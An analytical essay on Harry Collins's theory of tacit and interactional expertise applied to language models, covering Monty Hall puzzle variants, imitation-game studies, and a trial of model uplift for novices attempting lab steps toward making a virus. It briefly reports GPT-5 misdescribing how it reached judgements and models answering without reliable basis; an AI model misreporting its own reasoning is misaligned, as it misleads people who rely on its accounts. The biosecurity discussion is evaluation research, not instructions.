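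The study supports Collins's claim that physicists use knowledge that a paper does not contain. It is weaker evidence that written text as a whole lacks this knowledge. Some respondents looked up Clapham or his journal online, and what they found helped them decide. Collins also thinks outsiders could judge better if someone told them which signs experts look for. Once he published those signs, they were available in writing to both people and language models.

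### What a word-counting program could detect

arXiv's program, which read only the text, would have flagged Clapham's paper. Physicists post papers on the arXiv website, usually before a journal has published them. Human moderators reject some submissions and move others to a section called "general physics", which physicists know to take less seriously. Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo note that arXiv does not explain this on the site, so a member of the public would not know.

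The program flags papers for the moderators to check. It compares the technical words in a paper with those in existing research fields, and separately compares its use of common words with the way physicists normally write. *A note concerning Primary Source Knowledge* (Collins, Reyes-Galindo and Ginsparg, 2017) reports its results on 55,667 physics submissions over one year. Excluding submissions it could not process, it flagged 88% of those the moderators rejected and 91% of those they diverted to general physics. According to Paul Ginsparg, who founded arXiv, the program also immediately flags topics that are long out of date (*Automating the Horae*, 2016). Software that had never taken part in a conversation therefore had access to at least some of the physicists' collective knowledge.

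Collins and Reyes-Galindo then looked for competent papers that specialists had stopped taking seriously. One was a 1996 paper by Joseph Weber, who had founded the search for gravitational waves but whose claims to have detected them had lost credibility by about 1975. If correct, the paper could have earned a Nobel Prize, but when Collins asked around the field in the late 1990s, he found nobody who had read it. The program did not flag it. The program also found nothing fringe about a 1989 paper that linked signals in Weber's detector and another in Rome to an exploding star, and it would have accepted a 1978 acoustics paper that a referee had dismissed as part of a "silly polemic".

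These examples show that the program could miss what specialists knew. They are weaker evidence about language models, because Collins and Reyes-Galindo picked the papers by hand, the low opinion of the acoustics paper came from one referee, and the program only analysed patterns of words. A language model can also learn from what other people wrote about a paper. For example, Collins has written at length about how physicists came to ignore Weber, and a model trained on those books could repeat the physicists' verdict. Collins and colleagues accept that future systems with more information might do better.

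Collins and Thorne also concede that models might arrive at similar criteria from written sources alone. They object that physicists would not trust a statistical measure of what most papers say, because it would rule out every radical new idea. However, they report no test in which a language model judged Clapham's paper or a similar one. They show that models do not learn as physicists do, but not whether models can still make the judgement.

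Collins and Thorne think that access to speech might eventually help language models. A model placed in a group of experts might learn from their conversation, as Collins did over 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists. He gained interactional expertise, which is fluency in the language of a field without the ability to practise it, but he still lacked the general physics training that the physicists had before they joined the field. Collins and Thorne think a model would likewise need structured exposure to the right groups in the right order, and they warn that feeding it large amounts of uncontrolled conversation would be dangerous.

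### The Monty Hall puzzles

Collins and the computer scientist Thorne tested language models directly with variations on a famous puzzle. In their account, new knowledge starts in conversation within small groups. Most new ideas fail, and people write more and more about those that survive, until the answer is settled. Language models should therefore do well on settled questions and much worse on questions that nobody has yet discussed in writing. On the settled question of whether vaccines cause autism, every model in their panel rejected the link.

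In the Monty Hall problem, named after a television host, a contestant chooses one of three boxes, knowing that one contains a car and the other two contain goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to show a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch. The remaining box has a 2/3 chance of containing the car, because the first choice had a 1/3 chance and opening a box that was bound to contain a goat does not change that. Scientific American's *See Why Everyone Gets the Monty Hall Puzzle Wrong* says that most people think the odds are even at this point.

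In 2023 Colin Fraser, writing on Medium, gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass. The contestant could see the car, but ChatGPT still recommended switching doors based on the usual odds. About a year later, models answered this version correctly. Collins tried another version, with solid doors and goats that left a trail of droppings on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT answered this one correctly too.

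Collins and Thorne then wrote a version set after an apocalypse. A few survivors agree to play the game, a contestant chooses box A, and the host reveals a goat in box C. Should the contestant change? The puzzle doesn't mention that a survivor might prefer an animal that gives milk and meat to a car with no fuel. If so, the odds favour staying with A:

| Choice | Chance of the car | Chance of a goat |
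|---|---|---|
| Stay with A | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Switch to B | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Take C, if the rules allow it | 0 | 1 |

In the last week of April 2025, they gave the puzzle to 20 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. All 20 recommended switching to B. Some answers mentioned the apocalypse, but none included the possibility that it might change what the prizes were worth.

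Collins and Thorne also explained the original problem and its solution to a group of people and asked them the new question. They received 14 replies and rejected four, two because they gave no explanation and two because they mainly disputed the standard solution. The other ten all said that a goat might now be worth more than a car, including two who wrongly thought the odds between A and B were even. Six of the ten advised staying with A, one wanted box C, and three said it depended on which prize the contestant wanted.

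Collins and Thorne conclude that the models seemed to improve on the earlier puzzles because human writing had changed. Presumably, people had discussed Fraser's glass doors online and the models had learned from that, or developers had added a correction by hand. Collins and Thorne predict that if their paper is published and discussed, models will handle the apocalypse puzzle differently within a year or two. They would again attribute the change to models absorbing what people had written, not to better reasoning.

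### How far the experiment supports the explanation

Even if all four people whose replies were rejected had overlooked the goat's value, 10 of the 14 people would still have noticed it, compared with none of the 20 models. But 14 of the models came from four developers, so the 20 were not independent subjects. The sample of people was small, and the paper does not explain how Collins and Thorne chose it.

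The people and the models also took the test under different conditions. The people had just heard the standard solution when they were asked about the same game after an apocalypse. They could guess that the apocalypse mattered, because otherwise the answer would be the one they had just heard. The models received only the puzzle. A fairer comparison would have given the models the same introduction, or asked some people the question without it.

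Switching is the correct advice if the contestant wants the car, but the puzzle does not say which prize the contestant wants. The models failed by not mentioning this ambiguity. Collins and Thorne did not ask them whether a car or a goat would be more useful after an apocalypse. If a model had chosen the goat and then changed its advice, it would have had the relevant capability, but the original puzzle would not have elicited it. The experiment used only one apocalypse puzzle, so it also cannot show how often models miss points of this kind.

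Someone had probably already written about a contestant who wants the goat. In a 2013 *xkcd* web comic, transcribed in explain xkcd's *1282*, a man happily leads his goat away from the show and tells it how much grass he has in his yard. *An alternative Monty Hall problem* (2025), a blog post from the month after the test, discusses a Tumblr puzzle in which one goat is worth far more than the car. Neither mentions an apocalypse, but both contain the idea that the models missed.

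Perhaps far more had been written about the standard answer. Collins and Thorne call this effect "overshadowing" and take two examples from the writer Nikhil Anand. He asked GPT-4o about a dead cat placed in a box with a radioactive isotope, a variation on Erwin Schrödinger's thought experiment. The model gave the cat a 50% chance of being alive the next day. Anand also asked how a farmer could cross a river with one goat, in a boat with room for both. The model proposed several trips, as if the farmer still had the wolf and the cabbage from the traditional puzzle.

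Collins and Thorne acknowledge that overshadowing could also describe the apocalypse result. This weakens their main explanation, because the two accounts make different predictions. If models fail because nobody has written about a question, they should also fail on new questions that don't resemble any famous puzzle. If overshadowing is responsible, those questions should be easier than altered versions of famous ones. Collins and Thorne did not test unfamiliar puzzles for comparison.

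ChatGPT solved the version in which the goats left a trail, which Collins had made up himself. This counts against the claim that models fail as soon as a question is new. ChatGPT might have generalised from discussions of the glass doors, but applying a written solution to a new situation is part of what people ordinarily mean by reasoning. Collins and Thorne say that how it succeeded "remains a puzzle". Their more modest claim, that some improvements come mainly from changes in human writing, is much easier to defend. They accept that changes in a model's design, size and training can produce other improvements.

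Testing their prediction would not settle the matter either. If newer models still missed the goat's value, Collins and Thorne could say that too few people had discussed the puzzle. If newer models noticed it, Collins and Thorne could say that people had since written about the puzzle or that developers had intervened, but someone who thinks models have become better at reasoning would also expect that result. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the puzzle on models from 2026, or a reply to the paper. If current models noticed the goat's value, that would show that the models of early 2025 are a poor guide to them, but it would not explain the improvement.

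A better test would use many new puzzles of similar difficulty. Researchers could publish half with solutions, keep the other half secret, and wait for new models trained on later text. If the improvement came from human writing about the puzzles, the new models would improve mainly on the published half, whereas better reasoning should help with both halves.

### Where missing community knowledge would show

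If Collins and Thorne are right, a model's lack of community knowledge is observable only in its answers to questions that people have not yet written about. On familiar questions, a model can give the same answers as a member of the community because the community has already published them. Testers would need a steady supply of unpublished questions, as they do to rule out memorisation. They could not treat success on old questions as evidence that a model would handle new ones.

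The fringe-physics study suggests a more direct test than another version of Monty Hall. Researchers could take newly submitted physics papers, before anyone had commented on them publicly, and ask physicists and models for one-word verdicts on whether each was worth reading. If a model agreed with the physicists about as often as they agreed with each other, it would have the relevant capability, however it had learned it. Consistent disagreement would be evidence for Collins's view, especially if the model did better on older papers whose reputations were already described in print.

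Some of the failures that Collins attributes to missing socialisation should appear on more ordinary questions. In June 2026 he, Thorne and two colleagues published a classification of 13 kinds of failure in language models. Three concern reflexivity, or how a model assesses its grounds for a claim. Four concern how models interact with people, and six are simple technical mistakes. The four researchers trace all 13 mainly to where models get their information.

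Cardiff Metropolitan University's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026) reports the researchers' view that people develop a "classroom sensibility" from an early age, which includes knowing when the evidence is good enough and when to admit uncertainty, whereas models have a "response imperative", a tendency to answer whether or not they have a reliable basis for doing so. A tester can look for this tendency by asking about a book that does not exist and seeing whether the model describes its plot. The classification gives an example of each kind of failure, which is enough to show that it occurs. Researchers would have to test each kind repeatedly to find out how common it is or whether newer models still do it.

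## Testing interactional expertise with the imitation game

By the late 1990s Collins was joining in technical arguments with gravitational-wave physicists, although he could not do their calculations, help build their apparatus or contribute to their papers. He called this ability interactional expertise, to distinguish it from contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field and add to it. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) defines interactional expertise as the ability to talk a "practice language", such as the one tennis players or gravitational-wave physicists use among themselves. Practitioners have this ability too, but Collins and Evans are most interested in people who have it without doing the work themselves, such as specialist journalists and coaches who never played the sport.

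Collins's 2000 argument with Barry Barish, then director of LIGO, shows how demanding this kind of talk can be. LIGO's detectors were to be 4 kilometres long, and Collins doubted that a 40-metre prototype had taught the physicists enough about noise, the disturbances that can hide a signal. Barish replied that noise in the prototype was already close to the level LIGO needed, so the extra length would make up the difference. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which reflects light back into the instrument to strengthen the beam. It had not, but the large detectors would have to. Barish then agreed that this could introduce new noise, though he expected it to be tedious to remove and not a fundamental obstacle. In a note on the transcript, Collins challenges readers to work out his question before he reveals it. A reader who has followed every step but cannot think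 of a good question has less interactional expertise than Collins had.

### The strong interactional hypothesis

The idea came partly from a dispute over whether a computer needs a body to be intelligent. Dreyfus thought it did. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat answered with the case of Madeleine, a woman who was almost totally disabled from birth but who, according to the neurologist Oliver Sacks, spoke completely fluently. Collins took a position between them in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (2004). He argued that a community whose members could not sit down would never develop our way of talking about chairs, but that one person who cannot sit can learn it from people who do.

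Collins and Evans turned this into the strong interactional hypothesis, which holds that someone who has only talked with practitioners could, in principle, become so fluent that no test involving language alone would distinguish her from them. Collins and Evans describe it as a bold conjecture that may be wrong, and they now think it needs modifying for some people born with conditions that affect early brain development. It is also hard to test, because a talker who fails may not have had enough conversation with practitioners, and one who passes may have picked up something from practice.

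Typing answers about tennis exercises the ability to talk about tennis, not the ability to play it. On Collins's account, interactional expertise is therefore the only kind of expertise that a text-only test can examine directly. But if the hypothesis is true, a fully fluent talker and a practitioner would give equally good answers, and the test could not show which of them could do the work.

### How the game works

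Alan Turing introduced the imitation game in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. He started from a parlour game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a hidden man and woman, and the man pretends to be the woman. Turing proposed replacing the man with a machine and asking whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often as before. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that the five minutes and 70% often quoted as his pass mark come from a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000.

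Collins and Evans use the game to compare groups of people. A typical game goes as follows:

1. A judge who belongs to the group types a question.
2. A genuine member of the group and a pretender both answer it, and the pretender tries to answer as a member would.
3. The judge reads the two answers, chooses the one that seems to come from the member, and records a confidence rating and a reason.
4. After several questions, the judge gives a final verdict on the whole exchange.

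Researchers summarise the verdicts with the identification ratio:

identification ratio = (correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

A ratio of 1 means that every judge identified the pretender, while guessing would give 0 on average. A negative ratio means that more judges were wrong than right. If six judges out of ten are right, two are wrong and two cannot decide, the ratio is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4. Researchers often count a verdict as undecided if the judge gave it the lowest confidence rating.

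Different results can produce the same ratio. The ratio is 0 if ten judges all say they can't tell, and also if ten judges answer confidently but only five are right. In the second case the judges may have noticed real differences between the answers and disagreed about what those differences meant, so their reasons are worth reading alongside the score.

### Colour, pitch and sight

In 2004 Collins and Evans began running games with colour-blind people and with people who have perfect pitch, the ability to name a musical note on hearing it. Colour-blind people have listened to others talk about colour all their lives, whereas most people without perfect pitch have seldom heard those who have it discuss it. If fluency comes from conversation, colour-blind people should do well at pretending to see colour normally, and people without perfect pitch should do badly at pretending to have it.

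Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) reports that people could not distinguish a colour-blind person from someone with normal colour vision by talking to them about colour. Showing each person a coloured card would test directly whether they could see red. The original paper, *Experiments with interactional expertise*, reports more generally that judges could not tell people well socialised in a group's language from those who also had the practical experience, but could pick out people who lacked that socialisation.

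Collins and Evans then tested people who had been blind from a very early age. They doubted their own hypothesis and hoped to find where it failed. In one version of the game, blind people pretended to be sighted and sighted judges asked the questions. In the other, sighted people pretended to be blind and the judges were blind. The blind pretenders did much better than the sighted ones, and Collins and Evans were surprised that they did not reveal a limit to the hypothesis. Collins explains the difference by saying that blind people are surrounded by sighted people's talk, whereas few sighted people spend much time among the blind.

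Reversing the roles is a useful check because it shows that typed questions can expose a pretender. But it changes the judges as well as the pretenders. Blind people may be better judges of blindness than sighted people are of sight, since the sighted rarely have to think about what distinguishes them. To tell whether the pretenders or the judges account for the difference, researchers would have to give the same answers to different kinds of judge.

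### A sociologist among the physicists

Before the tests with blind people, Collins tried to pass as a gravitational-wave physicist himself. In the test described in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016), a physicist in the field set seven technical questions by email, and Collins and another gravitational-wave physicist each answered them. Nine more physicists from the field read the exchange, knowing that one of the two was Collins. Seven said they could not tell which, and two chose Collins as the physicist. *Nature* reported the test in 2006. Some later accounts get the vote wrong. For example, OpenScience's *Scientific Expert or Not. Does it matter?* reports that seven of the nine picked Collins.

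None of the judges was right, so the ratio is (0 − 2)/9 = −0.22. But all nine read the same fourteen answers, so their verdicts are good evidence about those answers and weaker evidence about how Collins would have done on seven other questions.

The organisers also limited the clues that could give him away. Collins and Evans explain that they banned mathematical questions and avoided personal ones, such as who had supervised his doctorate. They edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style and told the judges to concentrate on substance.

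*Spot the physicist*, a Physics World review of Collins and Evans's 2007 book, objects that a single mathematical problem would have exposed Collins. Collins and Evans argue that physicists are not doing mathematics when they talk in meetings or referee papers, and that many hardly need it. When the reviewer put this argument to an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, he replied that mathematics was central to his work.

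The objection weakens the test as evidence for the strong hypothesis. Collins admits that he could not do a calculation, so a mathematical question would probably have distinguished him from the physicists, even though the answer could be typed. He is an example of the hypothesis only if mathematics does not count as part of the language of physics. The ban on mathematical questions does less to weaken the more modest conclusion that he could discuss the field in words about as well as someone who worked in it.

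In 2015 Collins took a longer test to find out whether his expertise had faded. B. S. Sathyaprakash, a physicist at Cardiff, set eight new questions. One asked what kinds of noise a detector would avoid by being underground and very cold. Another asked what scientists should conclude if five years of observation, including a nearby supernova, produced no signal. Collins answered the questions, and so did three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work.

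Four groups of markers then scored the 72 answers in random order. They gave each answer from 1 point, for not knowing the physics, to 4, for knowing it, so the maximum total was 32. The table gives the average totals.

| Who answered | Marked by 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by 2 other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
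| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Other physicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists who knew his work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The gravitational-wave physicists scored Collins two points below their colleagues and six above the other physicists. The Physics World reviewer had argued that a physicist from another field would be a better referee than a sociologist with interactional expertise. The scores are some evidence against this, since the other physicists did only slightly better than the social scientists. But most questions required explanations in words, and refereeing a paper can also involve checking its calculations.

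Collins thinks the test underestimates how much he had lost. He had marked the physicists' answers on going underground as wrong and his own as right. His explanation, about wind changing the density of the air, had been correct a decade earlier, but physicists had since decided that tiny ripples in the ground were the serious problem.

He had also lost a kind of knowledge that the eight questions did not test. When LIGO detected its first gravitational wave in September 2015, he looked through the emails he had saved from the first two days and found 45 senders, of whom he roughly knew 20. He estimates that a few years earlier he would have known about 40. He could no longer tell how seriously to take many of the arguments, because he didn't know the people making them. He could therefore score close to the physicists even after losing much of what had made him an insider.

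### Language models as pretenders

In the most widely reported machine version, language models took the role of the pretender and an ordinary person took the role of the genuine member. Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen released their results in 2025 and published them in a peer-reviewed journal in 2026. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, nearly 500 people took part. Each judge talked to a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. A separate replication allowed 15 minutes. Jones and Bergen gave some models a "persona" prompt, which told them to adopt a particular human character and style. The last column below converts the percentages into identification ratios.

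| Pretender | How often judges chose it as the human | Identification ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | −0.46 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | −0.12 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | 0.24 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 0.28 |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 0.58 |

Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of the games. If they had seen no difference between it and a person, they would have chosen it about half the time, so something in the conversations led them towards it. Anyone who had reversed every verdict would have identified the machine in 73% of the games. People often describe the result as showing that judges could not tell GPT-4.5 from a person, but it is evidence that there were differences, and it shows that the judges misread them.

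The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's success without changing its parameters, so this is a clear case of elicitation. Bergen commented that the models could appear human but were perhaps less able to work out what that required.

A stricter experiment from early 2025 had the opposite result. In *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues followed Turing's instructions more closely, with no time limit and a game between men and women for comparison. All but one of their participants identified the machine, GPT-4 Turbo. The two experiments differed in the model, the prompt and the time allowed, so comparing them does not show how much the stricter rules mattered. OpenAI has since replaced both of its models, and the results are now mainly of historical interest.

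Passing as a person in general is a loose test of interactional expertise, because it doesn't require fluency in any particular field. In *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?*, Segersven and Arminen (2025) ran a pilot study closer to Collins's original idea. Rock climbers asked whatever they thought would distinguish a fellow climber from ChatGPT-4. The model passed in several areas of conversation but was unconvincing about bodily experience. Its answers got the facts and the slang right, but they were not credible about fear or the discipline of training.

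If the strong hypothesis is right, a model doesn't need a body to talk about fear as climbers do, because a good enough listener could learn this from climbers. The model's failure might then come from what it had read or from its training as a polite assistant. If later models still failed only on such questions, however well informed they were about everything else, that would be evidence that Collins underestimated what practice adds to talk. One pilot study with an old model cannot decide between these explanations.

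Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected Finland to be difficult too. Models are trained on much less Finnish than English, and spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language. In earlier games between people, even Finnish Somalis who grew up in Finland had found it hard to pass as majority Finns. The researchers preregistered a prediction that judges would do better than chance.

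In May 2026, 36 people completed the game online, each acting both as a judge and as the human respondent in someone else's game. Judges had to ask at least three questions, on anything they liked, with no time limit. The pretender was ChatGPT 5.2. The researchers described the experiment to the model, asked it for a suitable prompt, and used what it wrote. The prompt described a Finn aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone, makes small hesitations, forgets details and avoids arguing too neatly. ChatGPT 5.2 could apparently produce on its own much of what Bergen had found missing in the earlier models.

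The researchers instructed the model to match the length of the human's answer each time. This prevented judges from using length as a clue, but the researchers acknowledge that it may also have made the model's task easier.

In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided, for a ratio of (17 − 16)/36 = 0.03. Across all 178 questions, judges were right 66 times, wrong 70 times and undecided 42 times, for a ratio of −0.02. The model passed by the researchers' criterion because the final ratio did not differ significantly from chance.

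### How much 36 games can show

A ratio of 0.03 looks like almost perfect imitation, but another 36 judges might have produced quite a different number. The researchers scored each right verdict as 1, each wrong one as −1 and each undecided one as 0. The standard deviation, which measures how far the scores spread around their average, was 0.97. Dividing it by the square root of the number of games gives the standard error, a measure of how much the average would vary from one experiment to the next:

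0.97 / √36 = 0.16

The 95% confidence interval, about two standard errors either side of the result, runs from −0.30 to 0.36. With three judgements undecided, the lower end corresponds to roughly 11 right and 22 wrong, and the upper end to 23 right and 10 wrong. The experiment is therefore compatible with judges being right more than twice as often as they are wrong, but also with the model seeming considerably more human than the humans.

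"Not significantly different from chance" means only that 0 lies within this range. If 22 of the Finnish judges had been right and only 11 wrong, the difference would still have been just short of significant, and the model would have passed. This kind of criterion is easier to meet in a small experiment than in a large one.

Wellyanto and colleagues had the same problem with a harder game, in which a system built from ten years of one author's private messages tried to pass as that author. The author's friends and colleagues identified the real author in 13 of 20 rounds. This gives a ratio of 0.30, which is ten times the Finnish figure but also statistically indistinguishable from chance. In ten other rounds, the system competed against the author's friends, who were also pretending to be the author, and judges chose the system seven times. Seven or more heads in ten coin tosses is not unusual,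 although the same proportion would be remarkable in a large study. Wellyanto and colleagues treat both figures as only suggestive.

To support the claim that judges cannot tell a model from a person, researchers would need to decide beforehand how large a difference they would ignore. If they chose to ignore ratios between −0.1 and 0.1, the whole confidence interval would have to fall inside that range. With the spread of scores in the Finnish experiment, they would need about 360 games even if the result were exactly 0, ten times as many as Segersven and Henttonen had.

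### Judges who miss a difference that is there

Even a very large experiment with a ratio of 0 would not show why the judges failed. The pretender may be so fluent that the answers contain no clues, or the judges may overlook clues that are plainly in the text. Segersven and Henttonen accept that their ratio alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, so they also examined the reasons judges gave.

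The judges did worst when they relied on language, such as grammar, slang or typing errors. In the 58 rounds where language was their main reason, the ratio was −0.35. It was 0.14 when they looked for signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes, and 0.29 when they probed for known features of language models. The overall ratio was near 0 because it averaged rounds where judges were mostly wrong with rounds where they were somewhat more often right. The categories are rough, though, since the two researchers initially disagreed about 39% of the rounds.

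Colloquial Finnish misled the judges most. Sixteen judges mentioned it in 23 rounds, always as a sign that the writer was human. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times, a ratio of −0.57. One judge asked what advice the respondents would give their ten-year-old selves. One answer recommended buying Bitcoin at 18. The other told the child not to worry so much about what people think, and used a spoken form roughly like "gonna". The judge took the second answer to be the human's because of that word and a missing comma, but the model had written it.

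In earlier games between people, language had been the most accurate clue, because outsiders were usually given away by their awkwardness with local speech. The Finnish judges seem to have applied the same rule, which was reasonable for people, to a pretender on whom it no longer worked.

In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) separately measured how much evidence of its source a text contains and how much of that evidence judges notice. They collected answers from people and from GPT-5 to questions about short stories in which characters lie, joke or misunderstand one another. They kept only correct answers and paired each of GPT-5's with a human one. A simple statistical classifier using 12 features, such as punctuation, typing errors and length, correctly distinguished GPT-5's answers from human ones 92.5% of the time.

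Human judges did much worse. On a sensitivity score where 0 is chance and higher is better, the 1,920 people who judged the pairs scored 0.77 when asked to find the machine's answer and 0.27 when asked to find the human's. In an earlier round with GPT-4's answers, people had scored 1.36 and 1.10. Many still treated a long answer as a sign of a machine, which was a good rule for GPT-4 but not for GPT-5. GPT-5's answers differed from the human ones mainly by their denser punctuation and fewer typing errors. People who often used chatbots were more likely to notice these differences, at least when they were looking for the machine.

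GPT-5 scored above 2 as a judge on both tasks, but it often misdescribed how it decided. For example, it said it took greater detail as a sign of a machine, when in its choices it took detail as a sign of a person. Like the human experts whose skill is partly tacit, it could use clues that it could not accurately describe.

Nobody had told GPT-5 to imitate a person, so the classifier's success does not show that a machine can always be caught. The Finnish prompt asked for incomplete sentences and hesitations, and a model that followed such instructions might remove the clues the classifier used. Still, Zhao and colleagues show that human judges' failure to tell two sets of answers apart is weak evidence that the answers are alike.

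Collins's 2015 test supports the same conclusion about expertise, because every group of judges marked the same answers. Gravitational-wave physicists gave their colleagues ten points more than they gave the social scientists. Social scientists who did not know Collins's work gave both groups 19. They could not recognise the difference in the text, so if they had been the only judges, the social scientists being judged would have passed as gravitational-wave physicists.

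A game therefore needs evidence that its judges can detect a pretender. One way to get this is to include a pretender who should fail and see whether the judges notice. Jones and Bergen's judges identified ELIZA in 77% of games, so they were not always guessing. But ELIZA follows simple rules from the 1960s, so catching it that often is a low standard for judges of a modern model. For a specialist field, a better control would be a bright outsider who had spent a few weeks reading about it.

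### Having the expertise or only seeming to

Collins says he passed in 2006 because he understood the physics he was discussing, and he rejects the idea, tempting to newspapers and readers, that his performance was a hoax. The word "pretender" makes his position sound odder than it is. A blind person who passes as sighted says many false things about herself, but she does know how sighted people talk. Similarly, ChatGPT 5.2's false claims to be a young Finn are not evidence against its command of Finnish conversation.

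Interactional expertise is the ability to talk competently about a field, so someone who would reliably do so in any conversation has it, and no further performance could show that they only seemed to. Inferring this ability from one short game is risky, because a candidate could prepare seven good answers in advance, or be lucky in the questions, and then have no answer to the eighth. The best protection is to ask varied, unpublished questions.

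Interactional expertise, as defined here, concerns only how a machine would talk. Ned Block's objection to Turing, that a machine might pass every time by looking up stored replies, is about what goes on inside it. Segersven and Henttonen think that critics who call a pass mere surface mimicry underestimate how much competence fluent conversation requires. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) offers some support for this view. In that study, language models imitated one another over 50 to 80 trials for each pair. The resulting ranking broadly matched the one from conventional tests, with versions of Gemini, GPT and Claude near the top, although the game included no conventional test questions.

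The competence a pass shows depends on whom the pretender was imitating. Bergen thinks the general version of the test increasingly measures humanlikeness, and GPT-4.5 did well partly by making mistakes as a person would. It might also be able to converse competently with physicists or climbers about their fields, but passing for an ordinary person for five minutes does not test that.

A player can also fail the game despite understanding the field. GPT-5's answers to the stories were all correct, but their punctuation revealed that a model had written them, and an accent or an unusual phrase could likewise expose a person who understood a field perfectly. Collins and Evans edited signs of style out of the answers in 2006 for this reason. They also deny that a person must pass the game to have interactional expertise. Several critics took them to have made passing a criterion, including Goddiksen,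 whose *Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise* (2014) also found inconsistencies in how they use the term. Collins and Evans reply that real games are too messy to provide such a criterion, and that most games compare groups rather than test individuals. They suggest that people who claim the expertise ask themselves which questions they could not answer. Testers can do the same for a model by recording which questions expose it, as the climbers did with fear.

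A clear pass by a language model in a specialist field would be the hardest result for Collins to reconcile with his views. He and Evans wrote in 2015 that individuals can acquire full understanding of a practice through talk alone, but Collins also held that computers cannot be intelligent because they cannot be socialised. Suppose a current model took his place in the gravitational-wave game, with new questions, edited answers and a panel of physicists who could reliably catch well-read outsiders. If the physicists could not pick it out over many games, he would have to accept either that reading can substitute for socialisation or that interactional expertise does not require socialisation.

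## Whether written tests show practical and original expertise

Collins passed as a gravitational-wave physicist in a written exchange, but he lacked contributory expertise because he could not do the field's work or add to it. Collins and Evans hold that conversation can teach someone to understand a practice, but not how to do it. They test understanding by talking with a person and practical skill by looking at what the person gets done.

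In some fields the work is writing. Programmers write code and mathematicians write proofs, so a system that only outputs text can do the work, and a tester can examine the result. Virologists also write papers, but they do their experiments at a laboratory bench. Adding to a field takes more than routine work, because the result must be new and other specialists must find it worth using. The evidence about language models differs considerably between laboratory biology, computing and mathematics.

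### Written tests of laboratory skill

Governments and AI developers worry that a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Many people assume that textbook knowledge would be of little use to such a person, because biologists learn much of their craft from one another, including how to keep samples uncontaminated and how to recognise healthy cells by eye. Developers therefore also test models on practical problems.

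One such test is the Virology Capabilities Test. Virology experts wrote and reviewed its questions, which cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting but exclude explicitly hazardous material. A question might describe a failed experiment and ask for the most likely cause. Developers often publish the scores in a system card or technical report, which describes a model and how they tested it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, includes the language model Beam's results on this test and on a related one about human pathogens that biosecurity experts consider possible weapons. Beam's developers describe the virology test as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

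An examiner can mark an answer right only if some expert has already put the right answer into words. Written tests can therefore cover practical knowledge that experts could state but seldom publish, but not somatic tacit knowledge, which depends on the body. The score lacks construct validity as a measure of general laboratory skill, meaning that the test does not measure what it is taken to measure.

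A written question about a failed experiment also makes the model's task easier, because the writer has already noticed that something is wrong and chosen which details to mention. In a laboratory, that may be the hard part. With a photograph, the model has to find more of those details itself. Beam's developers say they left out all 172 of the full test's 279 questions that require images. Beam's score therefore comes from questions in which an expert had already put everything relevant into words.

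A high score is good evidence that a model can reach the right diagnosis when a specialist describes the problem. It is weaker evidence that the model could help a beginner, who may describe the problem badly or be unable to carry out the advice.

### A trial in a working laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help beginners with real laboratory work. The participants were 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, who had eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

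The participants worked on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of the tasks formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how, and participants chose their materials from a list that included irrelevant items. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which participants had used models.

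| Outcome | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Only nine people completed the core sequence, too few to show whether the models helped. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

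Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that success on a typical task was 1.42 times as likely with models, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit but does not rule out no benefit. They added this analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance. Participants with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, but these results are not independent. Someone who fails an early step cannot reach the later ones, so one early advantage can show up several times.

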